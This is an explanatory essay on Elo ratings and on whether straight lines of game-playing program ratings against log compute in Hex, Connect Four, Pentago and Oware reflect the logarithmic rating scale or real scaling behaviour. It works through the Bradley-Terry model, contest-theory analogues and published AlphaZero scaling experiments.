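# Elo as a scale of skill, and whether straight lines against log compute come from the scale

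## Elo ratings, and the straight lines drawn with them

An Elo rating summarizes a player's results as one number, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physicist in Wisconsin, developed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970, as Elo recounts in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). The method is now also used in Go, video games, sports and the comparison of language models.

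Computer scientists have found that each time a game-playing program gets ten times the computing power, its rating rises by roughly the same amount. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies computing power by ten, the ratings fall near a straight line. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports such a line for past chess programs, with computing power explaining 88 percent of the variation in performance and everything else, including better algorithms, explaining the other 12 percent. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found similar lines for the board game Hex, and Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found them for Connect Four and Pentago.

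An Elo rating is a logarithm, and compute is also plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the lines may be straight because of the scales.

### What a rating difference predicts

The system works with the expected score: average points per game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

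If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and E is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or 76 percent. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 91 percent. The weaker player's expected score is 1 − E.

Berg points out in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that an expected score is not a probability of winning, since well-matched chess players often draw. A 76 percent score over 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

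The formula uses only the difference Rb − Ra, so adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves every prediction the same. Elo called the numbers for each level of skill "entirely arbitrary" and kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because chess players were used to it. Researchers set the zero where it is convenient. Jones sets it at perfect play, so all his programs that fall short of that have negative ratings. A 1500 in one set of players therefore can't be compared with a 1500 in another unless somebody plays in both.

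The 400 is also a convention. American chess already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and a player one class above an opponent was expected to score about 75 percent. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) reconstruct how this led to 400. A 75 percent score means odds of 3 to 1, and the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477. Rounding that to a half makes one class worth half a power of ten in the odds, so a full power of ten is 400 points. If Elo had picked 100, every gap would be a quarter of its present size and the predictions would be identical. The choice of 400 therefore affects the slope of any line drawn with Elo ratings, but not whether the line is straight.

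### Updating ratings, and fitting them

Chess federations revise ratings as results come in. The rule is

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is the score the player actually got, E is the expected score, and K sets how far a result can move the rating. The regulations that FIDE (2023) approved set K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for players below 2400, and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

Suppose an 1800 player beats a 2000 player and both have K = 20. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. The 1800 player would have gained 5.2 points from a draw and lost 4.8 from a defeat. If the 1800 player scores 24 percent against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel over time. If the player scores better than that, the rating rises until they cancel. FIDE adds up the changes over a month before applying them, which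 gives slightly different numbers from updating after every game.

This rule suits people, who improve and decline, because it gives old results less weight over time. A trained program whose settings no longer change stays equally skilled, so for programs researchers usually collect all the games and find the set of ratings that makes the results most probable, regardless of the order of play. Jerdee and Newman, in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, point out that this method can fail because some ratings become infinite unless a chain of victories leads from every player to every other. For example, a player who has never lost has no upper limit on its rating. The usual solution is to add a mild starting assumption that extreme ratings are unlikely.

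Neumann and Gros fitted ratings in this way for 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. Their lines don't depend on K, but they do depend on which programs were in the pool, because each rating is calculated from all the programs' results together.

### Playing strength and its logarithm

The model underneath is older than Elo's system. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank chess players who had not all met equally often. As Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive number for strength and assumed that a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability

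P = a / (a + b)

Zermelo tested his formula on the New York tournament of 1924. A year before Zermelo, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar method for comparisons in general, using the bell-shaped normal curve. The subject then got little attention for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at Zermelo's formula in 1952. Statisticians now call it the Bradley-Terry model.

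Elo's original model was closer to Thurstone's. He assumed that a player's performances follow a normal curve around an average. The formula above instead uses the logistic curve, which the Bradley-Terry model implies, and its expected scores are slightly different. At a gap of 200 points both curves give 76 percent. At 400 the normal curve gives 92 percent and the logistic 91, and FIDE's printed table still uses 92. At 600 the normal curve gives 98.3 percent and the logistic 96.9. Elo calculated that 100 games between players 600 points apart would not be enough to tell which curve was right, and that it would take about 1,000.

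In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of winning, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are a/b. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, then A must be a 100 to 1 favorite over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to produce the whole model.

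An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength. The difference between two ratings is therefore the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, in units Elo chose. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a difference of 400 points, and multiplying the odds by 10 again, to 100 to 1, adds another 400.

An example in Elo's book shows how much this changes the numbers. On the familiar scale, a novice has 1000, an expert 2000 and a world champion 2700. If their strengths are written directly, with the novice still at 1,000, the expert has 316,200 and the champion 17,780,000. Both lists predict the same results. Elo thought most players would not find the second one flattering. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's more technical reason for liking logarithms, which is that differences between players can be compared directly on a log scale.

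### The other axis

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Experiments cover such a wide range of it that researchers plot its logarithm, so that each equal step to the right is a tenfold increase. A log-linear curve is a rating that rises by the same number of points at every such step. Take a made-up program that gains 200 points per tenfold:

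| Compute | Rating | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 400 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 31.6 |

The ratings form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Plotted against compute itself, they form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, because the first 200 points take 9 units of compute, the next 200 take 90 and the next 200 take 900. The last column describes the same program, whose playing strength grows as the square root of compute. Neumann and Gros show that a log-linear Elo curve is equivalent to a power law in playing strength. The exponent is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400 (here 200/400, or one half).

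Compute can also refer to two things: training compute, which a program uses while it learns before the match, and thinking time, which it uses to choose each move. Older chess machines such as Deep Blue used their computing power to look further ahead during the game. Most of the recent experiments use AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and a search through possible continuations helps it pick moves. AlphaZero uses compute both during training and during play. Its practice games also involve search, and Neumann and Gros count that search as training compute.

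Jones separated the effects of training and search by varying the amount of training while fixing the search in the rated games at 64 positions per move. He then varied the search as well, from 1 position to 512. On the 9×9 Hex board, ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search with no loss of rating. But when he let a single trained network search more, its rating rose and then leveled off. His straight line runs through the best rating that any trained program reached at each level of compute, which he calls the compute frontier. Ratings can follow a straight line for training but not for thinking time, or the reverse.

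### Three things "artifact" can mean

Calling the straight line an artifact means saying that it comes from how people measure skill, not from the programs. The claim has at least three possible meanings, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

A straight line of Elo against log compute can be a product of the rating's logarithmic scale. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and many curves look fairly straight once both axes are logarithmic. The newest example comes from Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), who trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. Because the games have no opponents, they had all agents play the same set of levels and, for each pair of agents, counted the higher score on a level as a win. Elo ratings fitted to these wins rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase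 in training compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, steadily enough to forecast larger training runs. The average game score of the same agents did not extrapolate well. Zheng and colleagues say they fitted a straight line because Elo is already a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with the suspicion that the scale produces the line. But converting scores to Elo did more than take a logarithm, because it also discarded the margin of every win.

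The choice of scale can also change the practical conclusion. If one developer's compute grows tenfold a year and another's only triples, the gap between them on a log-linear Elo scale widens forever. If both are instead scored against a fixed opponent, the gap eventually closes, because neither can score more than 100 percent. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure that has a ceiling.

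However, a logarithm does not straighten every curve. If strength doubled with each added unit of compute, the rating would curve sharply upward on the same graph. If strength grew only as fast as the logarithm of compute, the rating would flatten out. A straight line therefore rules out some relationships between strength and compute, and this version of the charge depends on how much it rules out.

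"Artifact" can also mean that the model of who beats whom is wrong. Jones says Elo's central limitation is that it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. In rock-paper-scissors, where this fails, the ratings are useless. The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption, that the odds multiply exactly. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) rejected that model on all eight sets of real results they tested, including chess and Go. This matters particularly for long lines. Programs 1,200 points apart should have odds of 1,000 to 1, so the weaker one would win only about once in the 1,024 games Jones played between each pair. Nobody really measures a gap that large head to head. It is calculated by adding up smaller gaps between programs in the middle, so its accuracy depends on the model. It also depends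 on the choice of curve, since a 98.3 percent score is a 600-point gap on Elo's normal curve and about 705 points on the logistic one.

Ratings often flatten at the top, and this can come from how the ratings work rather than from extra compute helping less. Draws count as half a point and pull scores toward 50 percent, a different set of opponents can stretch or squeeze the gaps, and the meaning of a given number can drift in a list that runs for years. Any of these could bend a line that should be straight, or hide a real bend. Some bends are real, though. Neumann and Gros checked their Connect Four programs against a solver that never makes a mistake, and the ratings leveled off just where the programs caught up with it. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the best achievable rating did not follow one straight line all the way, and they attributed this to a known problem in how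 such agents learn.

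## What a straight line against log compute says about winning odds

A straight line of Elo against log compute is also a statement about winning odds, and a little algebra converts one into the other. Suppose a program's rating rises by s points with each tenfold increase in compute C. Then

r = s · log10(C) + constant

Let program A have compute Ca and program B have compute Cb. Subtracting B's rating from A's removes the constant, and the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio:

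ra − rb = s · log10(Ca/Cb)

An Elo difference is also 400 times the base-10 logarithm of A's winning odds. Setting the two expressions equal, dividing by 400 and undoing the logarithm gives

odds = (Ca/Cb)^(s/400)

The power s/400 is the scaling exponent. Every step also works in reverse, so a log-linear Elo curve and a power law in the odds are equivalent. Neumann and Gros write the power law as an expected score, where A scores 1/(1 + (Cb/Ca)^α) on average and α is the exponent. In games with draws, "odds" means the expected score divided by one minus the expected score.

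| Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Score with 2× the compute | Score with 10× the compute | Compute ratio needed for 10 to 1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 54% | 64% | 10,000 |
| 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 66 |
| 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% | 10 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 6.3 |
| 800 | 2 | 80% | 99% | 3.2 |

The 220-point row uses the slope Neumann and Gros measured in Connect Four and Pentago, and the 500-point row uses the slope Jones reports for Hex. Jones says that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about 2/3 of the time. Neumann and Gros point out that this corresponds to an exponent of 1, which is lower than Jones's data imply. Doubling the compute gives a win rate of 67 percent with an exponent of 1 and 70 percent with an exponent of 1.25, but the gap in odds grows with the compute ratio. With a thousand times the compute, the odds are 1,000 to 1 and about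 5,600 to 1, respectively.

At an exponent of 1, both sides win the same number of games per unit of compute. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same formula for fights over resources, in which the winner takes everything both sides brought. With an exponent of 1, a side with 2 units facing a side with 1 ends up with all 3 units two times in three, so on average it ends with the 2 units it started with. With a higher exponent the richer side gains on average, and with a lower one the poorer side does. By this standard, Hex favors the program with more compute, and Connect Four favors the one with less.

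### What the logarithm contributes

Logarithmic scales do not turn every curve into a straight line. The table below gives the ratings of four made-up programs that all gain 200 points from their first tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Strength is a power of compute | Each added unit multiplies strength | Strength grows with log compute | Program soon reaches perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
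| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 | 2,200 | 291 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 22,200 | 350 | 250 |

All four programs could have Elo ratings that predict their results perfectly, but only the first program's ratings form a straight line against log compute. The size of an Elo point is a convention, but finding out which column a real program resembles takes measurement.

Economists use the rule in the second column to model conflict. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two ways of turning each side's resources into a chance of winning. In one, the odds are the ratio of resources raised to a power, which is the same equation as the compute law. In the other, the chance depends on the difference:

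P = 1 / (1 + exp(k(Cb − Ca)))

The difference rule is the Elo formula with resources in place of ratings. If games worked this way, ratings would follow a straight line against compute itself and curve steeply upward against log compute. Hirshleifer thought the difference rule suited battles where the weaker side has refuges or the stronger side tires. He also objected that under the ratio rule, a side that commits nothing always loses everything. His objection applies to the bottom of Jones's curves, because an untrained program that moves at random still wins the occasional game. The power law therefore can't hold all the way down to zero compute, and Jones's curves do start flat, at the level of random play, before they climb.

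The third column shows slower growth, in which the rating rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues show that this is a boundary case. If one developer's compute grows tenfold a year and another's triples, the first developer's lead would settle at about 129 points, or a 68 percent score, instead of growing forever as on a log-linear curve.

Real programs have also produced other shapes on the Elo scale. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports programs for Oware and Checkers whose Elo ratings rose with the size of the neural network, then fell as the networks got larger still.

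The logarithms make it harder to tell curves apart over a short range. Between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, the third column stays within about 3 points of a straight line, a difference no ordinary experiment could detect. Over the full range from 1 to 1,000, it deviates by as much as 83 points. A straight line over one tenfold increase in compute is therefore weak evidence for a power law, much weaker than a line over several.

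### A straight line does not need the logistic curve

The straight line follows from a much weaker assumption than the logistic curve used in the Elo formula. Let F be the comparison function, the curve that turns a rating difference into a winning probability. F can have any shape as long as it always rises. Suppose A beats B with probability F(ra − rb), and this probability depends only on the ratio of A's compute to B's. The form of the rating curve then follows in three steps.

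1. Since F always rises, each winning probability corresponds to exactly one rating difference. The compute ratio fixes the probability, so it also fixes the rating difference. Write g(x) for the difference that goes with a ratio of x.
2. Take three programs with compute C, yC and xyC. The gap between the weakest and the strongest is the sum of the two gaps in between, so g(xy) = g(x) + g(y).
3. If more compute never lowers the rating, the only functions that turn multiplication into addition in this way are multiples of the logarithm. So g(x) = k · log(x), and

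r = k · log(C) + constant

This argument uses only one property of the rating system, which is that rating gaps add up. The logarithm comes from assuming that the winning probability depends on the ratio of the two players' compute. If the probability depended on the difference instead, the same steps would give ratings that rise in a straight line with compute.

The argument still holds when games can end in draws. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) studies contests in which the chances of a win, a draw and a loss depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. The expected score then also depends only on that ratio, so it can replace the winning probability in each step of the argument.

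A straight line against log compute implies that the score between two programs depends only on the ratio of their compute. A program with 2 units of compute should score the same against one with 1 unit as a program with 2,000 units does against one with 1,000. Anyone can test this without calculating ratings by counting wins, for example in matches between copies of a chess program with different thinking times. The line is straight if the score for a doubling stays the same at every level, and it bends if that score shrinks toward 50 percent as compute grows.

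### Close matches and distant matches

A chain of matches between nearly equal programs shows whether ratings rise steadily with log compute, but it gives almost no evidence about the shape of the comparison function F. Scores in these matches stay close to 50 percent, and over such a small range any smooth F is almost a straight line. Only its slope affects the result, and the slope just sets the size of a rating point. Testing the shape of F requires matches between programs further apart in strength.

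A rule from contest theory shows what can go wrong over long distances. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) describes a "serial" success function in which the side with more resources wins with probability

P = 1 − ½ · (smaller/larger)^α

Here too, only the ratio of compute matters, but the curve isn't logistic. With α at one half, a program with four times its opponent's compute wins 75 percent of games. Suppose five programs form a ladder, each with four times the compute of the one below, and each plays only its neighbors. Every match ends 75 to 25, so the Elo formula puts 191 points between neighbors, and the ratings form a straight line against log compute.

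The top program has 256 times the compute of the bottom one and is rated 763 points higher. The Elo formula predicts that the bottom program will win about one game in 82. Under the serial rule it would win one in 32, which corresponds to a gap of only 597 points. The formula's prediction for this match would be badly wrong, even though the line would be straight and the claim about ratios true.

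Jones let programs at all levels play one another and fitted all the results together, as did Neumann and Gros, rather than building ladders like this. If the comparison function is wrong, matches between programs of similar skill and matches between programs far apart imply different rating gaps, and the fitted ratings are a compromise between them. This could bend the line slightly near its ends, since programs there have more distant opponents on average than those in the middle.

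Matches between players of very different skill are also hard to measure. When Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four programs only by games against a perfect solver, several won no games and got a rating of minus infinity. The weakest program with a finite rating was almost 1,200 points below the solver. To fill the gap, they made weaker versions of the solver by adding randomness to its moves, and had these play both one another and the trained programs. They again found a straight line, with nearly the same exponent. This is good evidence that the line didn't arise because the trained programs had played only one another, but weaker evidence about the comparison function, because the large rating gaps were still sums of smaller ones.

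### The highest number wins

Jones noticed that his result for doubled compute resembles that of a simple game, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws n numbers and the other draws m. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to the first player. The first player therefore wins with probability

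P = n / (n + m)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with compute as playing strength. A player that draws twice as many numbers as its opponent wins 2/3 of the time, at every level of compute. This holds for any continuous distribution, normal or otherwise, because only the order of the numbers matters.

Jones suggested that Hex might work in a similar way. Each program would have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the program that picks the better strategy would win. He added that, on his evidence, he could only consider the match "serendipity."

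Economists had already studied the same game as a model of research competition. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a 2003 result by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms competing for a patent. Each firm pays for a number of experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the experiments.

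Fogelson and colleagues describe another analogy, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds lottery tickets in proportion to its playing strength, and a single random draw picks the winner. This is a good way to remember what the strength numbers mean, and it works for any set of players that fits the Bradley-Terry model. But the analogy doesn't specify how players get their tickets, whereas in Christiano's game they get one for each unit of compute.

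Under that rule, the game's exponent must be exactly 1, or 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. The exponent is somewhat above 1 for Hex and about 0.5 for Connect Four. The game can still fit both if the number of draws is a power of compute. Ten times the compute would then have to produce about 3.5 times as many draws in Connect Four and about 18 times as many in Hex. But this assumes the power law that the game was supposed to explain.

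### Luce's axiom and Yellott's cups of coffee

The same formula follows from general principles about choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it, the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability of first narrowing the set to a smaller group, times the probability of choosing the option from that group. Equivalently, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

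For example, suppose someone picks coffee over tea three times in four. If milk is added and they choose it half the time, the axiom implies that they choose coffee 37.5 percent of the time and tea 12.5 percent, which is still 3 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues derive strengths from the axiom by defining each option's strength as the probability of choosing it when every option is available. The probability of choosing it from a smaller set is then its strength divided by the total strength of that set. If only two options remain, with strengths a and b, the first is chosen with probability a/(a + b).

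Luce's axiom doesn't involve compute or any other resource. In economics, *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the rules for contests from a similar condition, that the contest between two parties doesn't depend on third parties. Jia and colleagues explain the extra assumption behind each rule. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the chances unchanged, strength must be a power of effort. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, strength must grow exponentially with effort, as in Hirshleifer's difference rule. The axioms therefore lead to the same question as the derivation above, whether ratios or differences of compute decide games.

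In Thurstone's model, each option's performance varies at random around an average, and the option that performs best on a given occasion wins. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, connected this model to Luce's axiom by asking what kind of variation would make the two agree.

Yellott imagined a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. The probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. He proved that within Thurstone's framework, only the double exponential family of distributions guarantees this for every k. The largest of a great many random numbers also roughly follows this distribution.

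A logarithm can arise when a player's performance is the best of several attempts. The largest of n draws from a double exponential distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by an amount proportional to log(n). Doubling the number of attempts therefore always adds the same amount to a player's average performance, just as doubling compute always adds the same number of points on a log-linear Elo curve. With a normal distribution, the largest of n draws also varies less as n grows, so multiplying everyone's attempts by the same factor changes the odds.

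The distribution doesn't matter in Christiano's game because both players draw from the same one, but it does when they draw from different ones. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) notes that Yellott's condition fails for a competitor whose wins come from occasional very good days. If a steady program and an erratic one are evenly matched, and each then gets a hundred times as many attempts and keeps only the best, the erratic one will usually benefit more. The odds then change even though the compute ratio hasn't. So a law based on compute ratios could hold among programs of the same design but fail between programs of different designs. The experiments with Hex, Connect Four and Pentago all compared programs trained with the same method.

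### Why a matching formula is weak evidence for a mechanism

A good fit doesn't show that Hex programs actually pick from a pool of strategies. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen routes to the Bradley-Terry formula, and many don't involve drawing the highest number. If two teams score at random at steady rates and the first to score wins, each team's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate. The formula also holds for a sudden-death shoot-out between two players, where each player's strength is their odds of succeeding in a round.

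The shoot-out also shows that the exponent can come from the rules of a game. If a player must get r successes ahead to win, where one was enough before, the odds are raised to the power r. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 when r is 2. A game that gives the stronger side more chances to use its advantage could therefore have a steeper Elo line, even if compute improves each decision by the same amount. Jia and colleagues describe the exponent as a measure of noise. When the exponent is near zero, the contest is close to a coin toss, and when the exponent is very large, the side that puts in more effort almost always wins. A low exponent may mean that extra compute helps little, or that the game leaves a lot to chance.

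Even a complete, error-free table of results from Hex or Connect Four couldn't show which kind of random variation produced it, because both are two-player games. Yellott proved that several different distributions of performance predict exactly the same results when options are compared two at a time. Telling them apart requires choices among three or more options.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the programs. Neumann and Gros (2024) measured how often each board position came up in training games. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, with the hundredth most common item appearing roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. This is partly because games branch. Every game passes through the few early positions, and later positions are spread over many branches. Even random play produced a similar pattern.

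The programs also evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, and larger networks did better overall. This suggests an explanation that researchers had already proposed for language models, that a larger network learns more of the list, starting with the most common items. Because the frequencies follow a power law, performance can too. Neumann and Gros tested the link by changing how randomly the trained Connect Four programs chose moves. The exponents for position frequency and playing strength changed together, even at settings where the quality of the chosen moves stayed the same.

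That is more support than the highest-number game has, because it connects the exponent to something measured separately from wins and losses. But the two exponents weren't related in the simple way that the language-model theory predicts, and the experiment varied network size, not total compute. Neumann and Gros write that they know of no complete model that explains scaling laws in any form of reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that AlphaZero uses.

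## Experiments in Hex, Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

The largest of these experiments used Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A game can't end in a draw, and with perfect play the first player always wins. Larger boards make the game harder, so Jones varied the difficulty by running the same experiment on seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9.

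He trained about 200 AlphaZero models and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. Pairs of snapshots for the same board played 1,024 games against each other. He also included MoHex, a Hex program that plays perfectly on boards this small, and fixed its rating at zero.

On each board, the compute frontier starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line, then flattens again at zero Elo, where the programs play as well as MoHex. Jones fitted one slope to all seven boards, 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, which he rounds to 500. On larger boards, the line shifts to the right but keeps the same slope. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so he could predict results on large boards from experiments on small ones, which need less compute.

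Programs for different boards can't play each other, so each board has its own rating pool. The Elo formula doesn't force the slopes in different pools to match, so the parallel lines are some evidence of a regularity in how programs learn Hex, not just in how people rate them.

### Very long gaps

Jones's win rate of 2/3 for doubled compute is slightly lower than his own slope implies, and his figure for large rating gaps is further off. He writes that a player 2,000 points behind wins about one game in a million. The Elo formula gives odds of 10^(2000/400), or 100,000 to 1. Odds of a million to 1 would require a gap of 2,400 points.

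No pair of his programs played enough games to observe either figure, so gaps this long are sums of shorter ones.

Jones checked the sums by rating the programs a second way, using only games against one top program. He played about 64,000 games for each, enough to measure gaps of up to about 1,900 points directly. The frontier had the same shape, but its slope was 600 points per tenfold instead of 510. That changes the exponent:

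| | All programs play one another | Each plays one top program |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold compute | 510 | 600 |
| Exponent | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| Score with 2× the compute | 71% | 74% |
| Odds with 1,000× the compute | 6,700 to 1 | 32,000 to 1 |

If the Bradley-Terry model described Hex exactly, the two slopes would agree apart from noise, but the direct matches were more lopsided than the sum of the shorter gaps predicts. The comparison function may not be quite logistic, or the top program may have been unusually good at beating weaker opponents, since every rating in the second method depends on how that program plays. The change of method affected the slope more than the straightness of the line, and an exponent for Hex is probably accurate only to within about 20 percent.

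### A knapsack game, checked against raw win rates

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros, physicists at Goethe University Frankfurt, started with a smaller game. In *Investment vs. reward in a competitive knapsack problem* (2021), they turned a classic packing puzzle into a two-player contest. The players take turns picking from sixteen items, each with a weight and a value. Neither may exceed a weight limit, and the player with the more valuable collection wins.

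They trained neural networks of different sizes on 40,000 practice games each, using a variant of AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Ratings rose by 400 points for every tenfold increase in the number of neurons. The exponent is therefore 1, and a network with Na neurons beats one with Nb neurons with probability

P = Na / (Na + Nb)

Neumann and Gros noted that Elo ratings assume a single number per player is enough, though other factors might also affect who wins. To check this, they plotted contours of the measured win rates for every pair of network sizes and overlaid the contours from the formula. The two sets of lines nearly coincided.

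This check is more convincing than a straight Elo line because counting wins doesn't require choosing a rating scale. Its weaknesses are that the game is tiny and that the experiment varied network size rather than compute. The highest-number game also produces the same formula.

The exponent of 1 also depends on measuring a network's size in neurons. These networks have two hidden layers of equal width, so doubling the width quadruples the number of connections between the layers. For wide networks, the exponent per connection would be closer to one half. The line stays straight either way, because a power of a power is still a power. But the exponents per neuron, per parameter (an adjustable number in the network, mostly the strength of a connection) and per unit of compute are different quantities, even for the same programs.

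### Exponents in Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Neumann and Gros then moved to games that people play. In Connect Four, players drop disks into an upright grid with seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, a player places a marble on a 6×6 board and then rotates one quarter of the board, and the first to get five in a row wins. Oware is a much older game from the mancala family, in which players sow seeds around twelve pits and capture some of their opponent's.

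Neumann and Gros reported two sets of size exponents. One comes from *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, presented in October 2022, for which they trained most of their networks for 2,000 steps. The other comes from their larger study, which had pools of 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. For that study they trained for 10,000 steps, repeated each training run six times, and also measured compute.

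| Game | Size exponent, first study | Size exponent, larger study | Compute exponent, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Pentago | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Oware | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago agree in the larger study, which is striking because a Connect Four player has at most 7 possible moves and a Pentago player up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that games may fall into classes that share an exponent. Oware doesn't match the other two, but they think its programs needed more training, and its size exponent was still rising when training stopped.

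The first study gives reason to be cautious about the match. The Connect Four exponent was barely half the Pentago exponent, and adding a third hidden layer raised it from 0.35 to 0.43. Neumann and Gros wrote that they had trained long enough for the largest networks to finish learning, but the later results make this doubtful. In the larger study, they fitted lines at several stages of training. The ratings were already close to a straight line early on, but the slope was shallower and rose toward its final value as training continued, so a straight line doesn't show that the slope has settled.

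Match conditions change the slope too. When Neumann and Gros made the same trained Connect Four networks choose their moves more randomly, the size exponent got smaller. Each exponent in the table is therefore specific to a game, a training recipe and a set of match conditions.

Compute exponents come from the frontier, so they may reflect luck in the best of many training runs. Neumann and Gros redrew the frontier using the average of six runs for each network size, and the exponents barely changed.

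They also made a prediction that doesn't depend on the size of an Elo point. If strength grows as the 0.88 power of network size, given unlimited training, and as the 0.55 power of compute along the frontier, then the best network size for a given budget should grow as the 0.55/0.88 power of compute, or about 0.62. Any factor that stretched both sets of ratings would cancel in the division. The prediction closely matched the sizes of the networks actually on the frontier in both games. Finding the best network at each budget requires only a ranking, so the logarithm in the rating can't have produced those observed sizes.

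The exponent for Hex, about 1.3, is more than twice the 0.55 of Connect Four and Pentago, and Neumann and Gros say the reason is unclear. The gap could come from differences between the games or from how the networks were scaled. Jones made his Hex networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by training both kinds of network on the same game.

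### Why ratings level off in a solved game

Hex on these boards, Connect Four and Pentago are all wins for the first player. If two perfect players play one game from each side, each wins once, so the Elo formula gives them equal ratings. A program that already plays perfectly can't gain Elo from more compute, so the straight line against log compute has to end at perfect play.

The shape of the ending follows from a short calculation. Let a perfect player meet a program that spoils its winning position in a fraction p of the games where it moves first. The perfect player wins every game in which it moves first, and a fraction p of the others. Ignoring draws, its score is (1 + p)/2, and its odds are

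(1 + p) / (1 − p)

| Winning positions the weaker program spoils | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 511 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

Cutting the share of winning positions spoiled from 10 percent to 1 percent is a big improvement in accuracy, yet it is worth only about 31 points. The curve flattens at the end because there are almost no more points to win, so the flattening doesn't show that programs have stopped improving. Fogelson and colleagues similarly observe that when a benchmark's score is capped at 100 percent, the logarithm of one over the error rate (roughly the number of nines in a score like 99.9 percent) can still rise in a straight line with log compute.

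In Connect Four, ratings stopped following the straight line at about the network size where programs came within ten Elo points of the perfect solver. By the calculation above, a program that close spoils no more than about 3 percent of the games it should win. Neumann and Gros excluded programs with larger networks from the fit.

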